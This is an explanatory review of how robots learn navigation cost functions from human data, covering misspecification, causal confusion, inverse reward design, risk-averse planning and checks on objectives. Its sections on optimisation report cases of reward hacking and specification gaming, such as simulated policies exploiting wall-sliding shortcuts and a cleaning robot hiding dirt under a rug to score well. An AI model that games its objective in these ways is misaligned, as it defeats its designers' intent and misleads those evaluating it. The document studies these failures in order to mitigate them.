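### Confident errors

A VLM can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Sethuraman and colleagues tested VLMs on 70 indoor images. The models identified the type of room at least 97% of the time but found only 42–54% of the labelled objects. The researchers warn that if a model reports a person who isn't there, or misses one who is, the weights will change unexpectedly. They suggest having several models check one another.

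Song and colleagues consider it unsafe to rely on a VLM alone, so they treat its answer as one cost among several. G2-Nav adds a fast check on lidar readings along the robot's predicted path. If the readings don't come from an object the system has already identified, the check sharply raises the cost there and makes the robot respond immediately.

These checks can prevent a collision but not a social mistake. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* describes a failure in which a long queue extends beyond the camera's view. The lidar correctly detects free floor in a gap in the queue, and the robot may cut in. A strict rule against cutting queues wouldn't help, because the software would have to recognise the queue to apply it.

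## Why can a cost function fit the human data and still be wrong?

A learned cost function can reproduce all of people's routes and choices and still send the robot through the flowers in the next courtyard. Several cost functions may fit the same data. The software may also use a wrong model of how people choose, lack information that people rely on, or mistake something that usually appears beside flowers for the flowers. Planning makes these errors worse because a search for the lowest cost tends to find places where the learned cost is too low.

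### Many cost functions, one behaviour

In the first courtyard, any value of c above 2 predicts that people will take the 14 m detour. Values of 2.5 and 50 therefore fit a year of such walks equally well, and more walks around the first bed won't narrow the range. But in the second courtyard, where the detour is 30 m, only values above 6 keep the robot off the bed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a cost function partially identifiable. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying every cost by the same positive number never changes which path is cheapest. A less obvious kind, called potential shaping, gives every place a value Φ and adds the change in Φ to the cost of each step:

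new step cost = old step cost + Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

Suppose a learned cost function adds Φ(next position) − Φ(current position) to the cost of each step, where Φ assigns a number to each position. Along a route, the intermediate values cancel, so the total changes by Φ(goal) − Φ(start). This is the same for every route, so no comparison between routes with the same endpoints can reveal Φ. The extra term doesn't matter if the robot always plans to the goal. But if it plans only a few metres ahead, its options end in different places. If Φ is 5 lower in the flower bed than on the pavement, the term lowers the cost of a short path that ends among the flowers by 5 relative to one that ends on the pavement. A map with one cost per cell can't contain such a term, because the term depends on the direction of travel, but a network that scores whole motions can.

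Observing people in more varied places can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite a proof of this by Cao and colleagues, which combines data from several environments. If the gardener takes the 30 m detour in the second courtyard but crosses the bed in a third, where the detour is 50 m, c must lie between 6 and 11. The closest evidence from real robots is the CREStE trial, in which adding rejected paths reduced interventions, but the trial did not measure how much of that reduction came from reduced ambiguity.

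### A wrong model of the person

To infer what people want from what they do, software needs a behavioural model, a rule that links the two. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common models. The optimality model assumes that people always take the best action. Boltzmann rationality assumes that they take better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value of the action), where β sets how consistent their choices are. The maximal causal entropy model is related to Ziebart and colleagues' method.

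Real people don't behave exactly as the optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy models assume, so Skalse and Abate ask which departures each model allows. The optimality model allows none. Under Boltzmann rationality, the learned reward still leads to the right behaviour in the training environment if the person takes the best action more often than any other, which allows many departures. Maximal causal entropy falls between the two.

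That guarantee doesn't extend to new environments. Suppose a gardener's c is 7, but on two days out of ten the gardener is distracted and walks across the bed. With only two routes, this split implies a cost difference of about 1.4 under both the maximum entropy and Boltzmann models. If pavement has a fixed cost of 1 per metre and β is 1, the estimate of c is about 2.35. The robot then correctly takes the detour in the first courtyard but drives through the flowers in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee the right behaviour after the environment's dynamics change, even if the model of the person is correct.

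*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far a learned reward function can be from the true one. The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two functions rank all behaviours identically. The paper considers errors in two assumptions: the discount rate, which sets how much less a later cost counts than an immediate one, and the dynamics, which describe how actions change the robot's situation. If either assumption is wrong by any amount, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

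Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. A shaping term that cancels out at a discount of 0.99 per step doesn't quite cancel at 0.98, and 1% of Φ remains at each place the robot visits. If Φ is −1,000 in the flower bed, the remainder lowers the cost of every step there by 10. At 0.99, the cost functions with and without the shaping term fit the person's behaviour equally well, but at 0.98 the one with the term attracts the robot to the flowers.

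These worst-case proofs show that large errors are possible, not that they are common, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of allowed reward functions might avoid some of these errors. The path costs described earlier are also plain sums with no discount. Wrong dynamics are a more practical concern. On Crusher, costs learned with a planner that ignored turning limits doubled the rate of safety stops.

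A third result is that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. This is because, under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, two very different reward functions can produce almost the same behaviour. If a person passes a tree on the left 51% of the time and the recordings happen to show 49%, the inferred preference reverses. This does little harm if the person hardly cares which side they take, but the same data could come from someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

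Researchers have tried to make behavioural models more realistic, for example by including risk aversion. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models reduced the error in the inferred reward. Another option is to learn the behavioural model from data, but Shah and colleagues found this difficult in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that software that favours simple explanations can't reliably learn both a person's preferences and their decision-making habits from a single stream of behaviour.

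The fixes on real robots have been narrower. Silver and colleagues cleaned up the Crusher demonstrations, which helped with particular driving errors but didn't address the general problem.

### Missing features

A person may also care about something the cost function can't represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down so that it carries a cup closer to the table. If distance from the table isn't among the robot's features, the software may change the weight of some other feature instead.

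Suppose a robot's cost function includes only path length and distance from walls, and a gardener repeatedly steers the robot around a flower bed on a route that runs along a wall. The software can fit this detour only by lowering the cost of being near walls. The robot then stays close to walls everywhere, and its cost function still doesn't penalize driving over flowers.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how well any available objective explains the person's input. They assume that

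probability of the input ∝ exp(−β × cost of the resulting motion)

Most methods fix β in advance, but theirs infers it along with the cost weights. If β is low for every set of weights, the cost function probably lacks a relevant feature, so the robot should learn little from the human's input.

Suppose the robot considers only path length, so the detour costs 14 and the direct route 10. With β = 1, the probability that a person takes the detour is 1.8%. With β = 0, length has no effect on the choice, and the probability is 50%. Five detours are therefore more than 16 million times as likely with β = 0 as with β = 1. If the robot observes them, it could ask what its cost function leaves out.

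The evidence comes from robot arms. Bobu and Bajcsy (2018) report in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that an earlier version of the method reduced unintended learning in an in-person study where people physically corrected a robot. Bobu and colleagues extended the method to demonstrations, but tested it with only a few features. They warn that a more flexible cost function may find a wrong but plausible explanation for a correction, so β stays high. Neural cost maps are especially prone to this error because they can represent thousands of patterns. Detecting it would take many corrections, varied enough that no single explanation fits them all.

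Missing information can ruin a learned reward even when the robot doesn't need that information to do the task. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In one experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received all the relevant features, but only 4% when the network received no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden.

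### Learning a correlate

A network may learn the wrong feature even when every relevant one is available. If every flower bed in the training data has a stone border, a network could penalise stone borders and still get every comparison right. The robot would then avoid harmless kerbs and drive through a flower bed without a border.

Researchers call it causal confusion when a learned cost function fits the human data for the wrong reason. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin.

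Tien and colleagues studied the problem in three simulated robot-arm tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known true reward, trained a network on them, and then trained a robot to maximise the network's reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
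| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the unsuccessful behaviour than for the behaviour trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the learned reward, not in the robot's ability to maximise it. In most training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot could then increase its reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

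High accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict good behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. By the same reasoning, the 83% agreement between CHOP's reward network and its annotators can't show how a robot will behave when it optimises that reward.

Removing irrelevant features greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant but used in the wrong way. Performance on scratching improved sharply when the researchers supplied a ready-made feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

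Another remedy is to collect examples in which the cause or its correlate appears without the other, such as beds without borders and borders without beds. PACER's shuffled training rankings and CREStE's rejected paths may help in a similar way. Both systems did well on real robots, but their tests didn't measure causal confusion separately.

### What optimisation adds

Random errors in a learned cost function don't average out, because the planner selects the path with the lowest learned cost, and the function is more likely to have underestimated the cost of that path than of others.

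Suppose 90% of paths cross familiar ground and have a true cost of 20, with a typical error of 2 in the learned cost. The rest cross unfamiliar ground and have a true cost of 24, with a typical error of 6. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest learned cost averages about 16 among 27 familiar paths and about 19 among 3 unfamiliar ones. A planner that compares these 30 paths will usually choose a familiar one, which is the better choice. With 1,000 paths, the averages fall to about 14 and 9, so the more thorough search will usually lead the planner to choose a worse path, over unfamiliar ground.

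In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition of this problem. In terms of costs, a proxy objective is hackable if switching from one available behaviour to another can lower the proxy cost but raise the true cost. Suppose the proxy sets c at 3 and the gardener's value is 7. In the second courtyard, switching from the detour to the direct route lowers the proxy cost from 30 to 18 and raises the true cost from 30 to 34. In the first courtyard, the same proxy isn't hackable if the detour and the direct route are the only routes, because both cost functions favour the detour.

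Reinforcement learning searches especially widely because a policy can try millions of behaviours during training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, and describes models trained with reinforcement learning as exceptionally prone to exploiting flawed objectives.

### Robots that slid along walls

The best-documented navigation case involves a flaw in a simulator. In Habitat, a widely used simulator of indoor spaces, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot's bump sensors would have made it stop. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that trained policies used this sliding to take shortcuts. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide around an obstacle could count as a straight path through it.

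To measure the effect, Kadian and colleagues scanned a 6.5 m by 10 m room and built a copy of it in Habitat. They tested nine policies, with 405 runs in total on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and another 405 in the simulated room. With sliding on, nearly all the policies succeeded close to 100% of the time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. Turning sliding off during the simulated tests raised the correlation to 0.844.

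This is strong evidence that sliding made the simulated scores misleading. The evidence that training with sliding produces worse robots is weaker. The table shows how the policies performed on the real robot. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the robot's path.

| Input | Trained with sliding, no motion noise | Trained without sliding, moderate noise | Trained without sliding, full noise |
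|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Colour images | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The best policy was trained without sliding, but among the three policies that used colour images, the one trained with sliding did much better than the other two. The amount of simulated motion noise also differed, so the table can't isolate the effect of sliding.

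In a later simulation study, *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) found that sliding can help with part of the training. They trained robots to find the place shown in a photograph. One design succeeded 83.6% of the time when they trained and tested it with sliding, and 31.7% when they trained and tested it without. When they trained it with sliding and tested it without, it succeeded 54.6% of the time, and further training without sliding raised this to 65.7%. They suggest that robots trained only without sliding get stuck so often that they rarely see the goal and don't learn to recognise it.

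Developers should therefore turn sliding off for tests and for at least the last part of training. Kadian and colleagues' robot trials support turning it off for tests, while the evidence for turning it off during training comes mainly from simulation.

### Optimising a proxy more cautiously

Fixing a simulator removes one known flaw. Other methods, such as inverse reward design, try to limit the damage from unknown flaws in the objective. Inverse reward design treats a designer's objective only as evidence of what the designer wants.

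Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, which in navigation could be ordinary human driving. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy encounters. Elsewhere, the two may differ completely. Their method considers every true reward consistent with this assumption and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. The true reward improves on that of the reference policy by at least

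r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, scaled so that the reference policy's proxy rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. D measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the reference policy's.

Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with P = 1 and D = 2 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.2. A second policy has a higher proxy reward, P = 1.5, but strays much further from human driving, with D = 8. Its worst case is −0.24, so the method selects the first policy. A policy that enters situations the reference policy never encounters has no guarantee, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

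In five test environments modelled on real-world problems, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that used a single fixed proxy. These tests were not robot trials, but CHOP and FlowPilot use a simpler version of the idea by keeping the trained policy close to its original behaviour. This constraint helped FlowPilot in simulation.

Penalising a robot for straying from the training data can fail too. When Tien and colleagues did this with simulated robots, performance got worse. They used a second network to estimate how far the robot had strayed, and the robot learned to exploit that network's errors as well. Liu and colleagues likewise find that their method depends on an accurate estimate of how often the policy encounters each situation.

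*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes giving a reward less weight where value estimates differ or human annotators disagree. In simulated tests with artificial annotators, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that errors come with disagreement. If all the annotators judge a path from an image that leaves out the flower bed, they may agree on the wrong answer, and the reward will keep its full weight.

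Designers can also penalise particular exploits. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulated a cleaning robot whose sensor couldn't distinguish removed dirt from dirt under a rug. Trained on the sensor's readings, the robot scored 23 out of 24 but delivered none of the four pieces of dirt to the bin. When Osei added penalties for covering dirt and for failing to deliver it, along with demonstrations of proper cleaning, the robot got the same score and delivered two pieces. Osei could write these penalties because the simulation was simple enough to list every way of cheating.

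## What should a robot do on ground its designers never considered?

A designer who tests a robot on pavement and grass may never think about flower beds. The software will still give flowers some cost, perhaps a default value or whatever a network outputs, and an ordinary planner will use that number as if the designer had chosen it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written objective as evidence about the intended one. How informative that evidence is depends on the environments the designer had in mind.

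### Reading a cost function as evidence

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the environment where they test the robot. In terms of costs, the likelihood is

probability of the written costs, given the intended costs ∝ exp(−β × intended cost of the robot's path)

The path is the one the robot would be expected to take in the test environment if it followed the written costs, and β sets how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around:

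probability of the intended costs, given the written costs ∝ prior probability × exp(−β × intended cost of the robot's path) / Z

Z adds up exp(−β × intended cost of the robot's path) for every cost function the designer could have written, including the one they chose. Dividing by Z stops the method from favouring intended costs just because they assign a low cost to every path.

Suppose the designer's test courtyard has a lawn where the first courtyard has flowers. The robot can take a 14 m paved detour or cross 6 m of pavement and 4 m of grass. The designer sets a cost of 1 per metre for pavement and 3 for grass, so the robot takes the detour. To simplify the arithmetic, let β and the intended cost of pavement both be 1, and suppose the only alternative cost function would have sent the robot across the lawn.

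If the intended cost of grass is 1, the designer had a 1.8% chance of writing the function that leads to the detour. If it is 3, the chance was 98.2%, so the evidence favours 3 over 1 by a factor of about 55. If it is 10, the chance was almost 100%. From the written cost of 3, we can therefore infer that grass is bad enough to go around, but very little about whether its intended cost is 3 or 10.

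Neither route in the test courtyard crosses any flowers, so the likelihood is the same whatever cost is assigned to them. The estimate of that cost therefore stays as uncertain as it was before the designer wrote anything. The same ambiguity lets several cost functions fit one set of human data, but here the software keeps the whole range of possible values instead of settling on one.

Z is hard to compute because it requires planning a path for every cost function the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of cost functions. The other treats the robot's path in the test environment as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, then applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

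### Planning for the worst case

A range of possible costs makes no difference if the planner minimises the average, because that is the same as planning with one average cost function. Risk-averse planning gives extra weight to the higher possible costs. The table shows five costs per metre that the software might sample for flowers, and what they imply in the first courtyard.

| Sampled cost of flowers | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour |
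|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 7 | 34 | 14 |
| Average | 13.6 | 14 |
| Worst case | 34 | 14 |

A planner that uses the average cost drives through the flowers because that route's average is lower by 0.4. A planner that compares worst cases takes the detour, even though flowers are no worse than pavement in four of the five samples.

A robot can calculate the worst case over a whole path or at each step. Suppose one sample gives flowers a cost of 7 and gravel a cost of 1, and another reverses them. A path with a metre of each has a worst-case cost of 8 if a single sample must cover the whole path, and 14 if each step gets its own worst sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. The whole-path version needs a single sample that has the worst value for every terrain, and a small set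 may not include such a sample.

The result also depends on what scores zero. If standing still scores zero under every sample, a robot very unsure about its surroundings will tend to stay put. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at the average features of the robot's routes in the training environment, which makes similar routes the default. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

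### Lavaland

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, a goal and, in the test maps only, lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The true objective was to reach the goal quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but the designer's version came from a world without lava. There were four conditions:

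- **Forgotten terrain.** The robot can identify lava, but nothing in training shows what lava should cost.
- **Disagreeing sensors.** Two sensors always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one and like the goal to the other.
- **Raw readings.** The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain name. The designer's objective is a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and goal.
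- **Classifier.** Software first labels each cell as dirt, grass or goal, and the designer's objective scores the labels.

The robot entered lava in a substantially smaller share of runs when it used inverse reward design with risk-averse planning than when it took the written objective literally. With inverse reward design, it avoided lava reliably in the first two conditions, and the results with raw readings were similar. Many formulas give matching scores to the three familiar terrains but differ on lava, so lava's worst-case score was bad even though the robot had no label for it.

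The classifier made the task much harder for both kinds of robot. It had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the goal, which attracts a robot that takes the objective literally. Inverse reward design also became harder, because it required finding a formula on the raw readings that reproduced behaviour based on labels, and working out how uncertain that formula was. Outdoor robots that look up costs in a table of terrain classes can also mislabel terrain that the table doesn't cover.

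Lavaland is a small simulation with no human designers. The method also needs its candidate objectives to include one close to the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot received terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent the true objective well.

### Good surprises, and asking the designer

Their own objection is that a risk-averse robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a giant pot of gold. In the courtyard, it might refuse to use a new path because nobody had tested it on that kind of brick. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to solve this.

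Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) turned this into a method in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. The software shows the designer a few candidate reward functions, chosen so that comparing them should reveal the most, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour. In their example, a booking program has learned that its user dislikes layovers but not whether they mind overnight flights. It asks the user to choose between a reward function that books a $6 overnight flight and one that books an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, so the answer provides information that an ordinary written objective, which reveals only the best option, would not.

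The experiments used simulated answers in a flight-booking task and on a 10 by 10 grid. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen questions did better still. But the questions all concerned a single training environment, so if it lacks lava or flowers, no answer can reveal what cost the robot should assign to whichever is missing.

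Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, therefore moved the questions to places the robot meets after deployment. The robot collects a batch of new environments, a person answers the same question separately for each, and the robot carries its updated estimate of the reward function into the next batch. In simulated grids, one question in each of ten environments was enough to identify the true reward function. With a single environment, the robot came close after about 50 questions but never identified it fully. When new features appeared with every batch, the batch method needed about 40 answers.

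The robot still has to act before the answers arrive, so Liampas kept it risk-averse until then. Some risk-averse robots stayed near their starting point because every route to the goal was too uncertain, a problem known as blindness to success. The answers again came from software that knew the true reward. A person would have a harder task, because they would have to judge each candidate by the routes it produces.

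### Conditional value-at-risk

Field robots need a less extreme measure than the worst case. A common choice is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst X% of outcomes for a chosen X. For the direct route in the table, the worst 40% of the samples are 34 and 10, so the CVaR is 22. A planner using CVaR goes around the flowers when the detour is 14 m and through them when it is 30 m. A planner using the plain average would go through them in both courtyards, and one using the worst case would go around them in both.

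*RCSP* (2026), which concerns robots among moving obstacles, explains that the worst sampled forecast alone is a poor guide because one noisy forecast can make the robot brake, hesitate or fail to finish its route even when most forecasts are safe. *STEP* applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) to traversability, treating the cost of crossing ground as a range of possible values that reflects risks such as collisions, steps and slipping.

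Papers label the setting in opposite ways. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that it uses 0.9 for the worst 10% of outcomes, while some other work uses 0.1. The figures below give the share of outcomes averaged, starting from the worst, so a smaller share means more caution.

### Measuring uncertainty in the field

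To use CVaR, the robot needs a range of costs for each patch of ground. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) got this range from an ensemble of 16 networks, each trained to produce a cost map from the same hour or so of expert driving. The networks' costs varied most on ground such as slopes and tall grass. The software computed the CVaR of the 16 costs in each cell. When the team replaced the networks with simple weighted sums, the maps hardly changed with the risk setting. An ensemble shows uncertainty only where its members' costs differ, so it can miss errors shared by models that are too similar.

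Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023), in *EVORA*, separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the robot collects: two bushes may look identical, but one stops the robot and the other gives way. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data. Their network predicts the probability of different levels of traction, the ratio of the speed the robot achieves to the speed it was told to reach. It also estimates how much evidence it has, based on how common similar ground was in training. The final prediction is

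(prior weight × flat distribution + evidence × network's distribution) / (prior weight + evidence)

The flat distribution makes every level of traction equally likely, and its prior weight equals the number of levels. With 20 levels and an evidence weight of 180, the network's prediction gets 90% of the total weight. With an evidence weight of 5, it gets 20%, and the result is close to the flat distribution.

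EVORA uses the two kinds of uncertainty differently. On familiar ground, the planner predicts the robot's motion using the average of the lowest tractions, so it can still take a risky shortcut if it saves enough time. If the ground's similarity to the training data falls below a set threshold, the planner adds a penalty for entering it.

Other systems detect unfamiliar ground with a network trained to compress and rebuild images of familiar terrain, because the network will rebuild new terrain badly. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses uncertainty about where a legged robot's feet will land, and reports up to 37% less error in judging which ground is feasible than with geometry alone. *SALON* (2024) describes a vehicle that avoids unfamiliar terrain while it learns from its own driving. Within seconds of experience, the vehicle performed about as well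 as methods trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data.

Unfamiliar ground isn't necessarily bad, so *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) stores uncertainty and traversability in separate map layers. An operator can then change the penalty for uncertainty without retraining the network. PATERN takes the bolder approach of giving new ground the same rank as known ground that feels similar.

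Most of these systems measure uncertainty about physics, while inverse reward design measures uncertainty about what the designer wants. This matters for the flower bed because EVORA measures familiarity using features learned to predict traction. If those features are similar for flowers and grass, the bed will seem familiar and get no penalty. The ensemble comes closer to inverse reward design because its uncertainty reflects how much its members differ in the costs they infer from human driving.

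### What caution costs

Triest and colleagues drove an all-terrain vehicle around a 1.6 km course with three risk settings and a map that simply marked tall objects as obstacles. A safety driver stepped in if the vehicle was about to hit something or missed a waypoint by more than 4 m.

| Cost map | Distance driven autonomously (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 1,465 | 3.21 | 7 |
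| Learned, average of the lowest 10% of costs | 1,482 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Learned, average of all costs | 1,498 | 3.29 | 3 |
| Learned, average of the highest 10% of costs | 1,592 | 3.14 | 4 |

With the cautious setting, the vehicle drove 6% farther and 5% slower than with the plain average, so it spent about 11% more time driving. It drove around grass about 25 cm tall that it could have crossed. Interventions did not fall, but there were too few, at three or four per run, to detect a modest improvement. In the 2026 trial of TravSUITE, added caution reduced average speed by 6% and collisions from two to none, again on a single course.

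Mild caution can save time. In EVORA's indoor trials, a small car raced around a track with artificial turf and fallen trees. It was fastest, and finished every race, when it planned with the average of the lowest 80% of tractions. It was slower with the more cautious setting of 60%. A rival planner that applied CVaR to total cost often stopped near obstacles. Outdoors, a Spot robot made three round trips with a penalty for unfamiliar ground and three without. It was faster with the penalty and needed no interventions. Without it, the robot got stuck among tall vegetation absent from its training data, and people had to steer it out.

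In Cai and colleagues' simulations, raising the threshold for familiar ground improved the success rate by up to 30% but made trips slower. In a separate test where vegetation covered 70% of the central area, increasing caution about traction eventually reduced success. The planner predicted so little movement that its plans became too short to route the robot around obstacles.

How much caution helps also depends on how well the robot can see. Zuo and colleagues varied the margin their planner adds for uncertainty about the shape of the ground. On the harder of two simulated cliff routes, the robot succeeded in none of 10 trials with no margin, 2 with a moderate one and 9 with the largest. On mountain terrain, where the sensors gave dense readings, it succeeded every time with all three margins because there was little uncertainty. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports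 that more cautious training improved both safety and success, since a robot that avoids dangerous situations is more likely to finish a long route.

Caution doesn't help when a robot treats wrong sensor data as certain. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) describes an off-road vehicle that slows down when predictions of its own motion are uncertain. At a creek, it stopped and reversed because lidar reflections off the water appeared in its map as a deep ditch.

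None of these trials identifies a risk setting that works everywhere. Triest and colleagues call the choice an open problem and say it probably depends on speed, surroundings and the operator's preferences. An operator who chooses a setting is therefore making another judgement about costs, by deciding how long a detour is worth taking to avoid ground that may be harmless.

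## How can anyone check a robot's navigation objective?

Engineers can examine a cost function on paper, test how it ranks a few chosen paths, measure the robot's routes in trials, and monitor the robot in daily use. The first two checks take little effort and put nobody at risk. Trials and monitoring take more work, but they also reveal faults in the sensors and the planner.

### Inspecting the cost function

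*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for the reward functions of self-driving cars. The checks work equally well for cost functions.

| Check | Problem to look for | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The objective rewards a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of an outcome | Fault, unless the designer can show that it is safe |
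| Preference order | The objective ranks two paths differently from people who all agree | Fault |
| Risk tolerance | The objective accepts more risk than people do | Fault |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour improves the robot's score | Fault |
| Missing attributes | The objective leaves out an outcome that people care about | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | The objective counts the same outcome twice | Warning |
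| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the objective until the robot did well in tests | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The designer hasn't recorded details such as when a trip ends | Warning |

To check the preference order, an engineer needs only two paths that everyone would rank the same way. Suppose a delivery robot has to travel 200 m, and its designer sets

cost = metres driven + 3 × metres left to the goal + 100 × collisions with people

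If the robot stays parked, its cost is 600. If it drives halfway, hits someone and stops, its cost is 100 + 300 + 100 = 500. According to this cost function, hitting a pedestrian is better than staying parked. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in seven of the nine published reward functions for which they could do the calculation.

Raising the charge for a collision to 1,000 corrects the order, because the crash now costs 1,400. But a completed trip costs only 200, so the robot may still accept a high risk of a crash. The risk-tolerance check finds the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected cost:

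p × 200 + (1 − p) × 1,400 = 600

The cost function favours driving as long as the robot completes more than two-thirds of its trips, or more than two trips for every crash. At that threshold, the robot collides once every 500 m. To require at least 1,000 km between collisions, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty to 2 million.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver crashes. Even the strictest of the nine published functions would allow crashes 2,000 times as often, although one of the nine was for a racing video game.

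One objection is that a robot learning by trial and error may respond to a huge penalty by staying still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the robot improves.

People can use the same kind of comparison to check a cost without knowing the software. In the first courtyard, with flowers at 3 per metre, driving through the bed has the same cost as driving an extra 8 m on pavement. A gardener may have no opinion about the number 3 but can easily say whether the flowers are worth an 8 m detour.

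Reward shaping and trial-and-error design were also common in the 19 papers Knox and colleagues reviewed. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping. One of them penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. A mobile robot's cost map could also easily contain redundant attributes, for example if an inflation layer and a social layer both penalise the same closeness to a person.

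These checks depend on somebody thinking of the right paths to compare. An engineer who has never thought about flower beds won't notice that the cost function leaves them out. Knox and colleagues also found no research on measuring how well an objective matches the interests of everyone it affects.

### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that can show whether a robot's values match a person's, which they compare to a driving test. In terms of costs, they call a robot aligned to within ε if, under the person's cost function, its behaviour from every starting point costs at most ε more than the best possible behaviour. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

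Suppose the gardener's c is 7, and the robot will work in three courtyards with the same bed but detours of 14, 30 and 50 m. The detours are worth taking if c is above 2, 6 and 11 respectively, so the gardener wants the robot to go around the first two beds and through the third. Two questions are enough to test this:

- Does the robot's cost function rank the 30 m detour above the direct route? It does if c is above 6.
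- Does it rank the direct route above the 50 m detour? It does if c is below 11.

The tester doesn't need to ask about the 14 m detour, because any robot with c above 6 takes it. Any value between 6 and 11 produces the right behaviour in all three courtyards, so the tester doesn't need to find the robot's exact cost for flowers. A test can therefore be much shorter than the process of learning a cost function.

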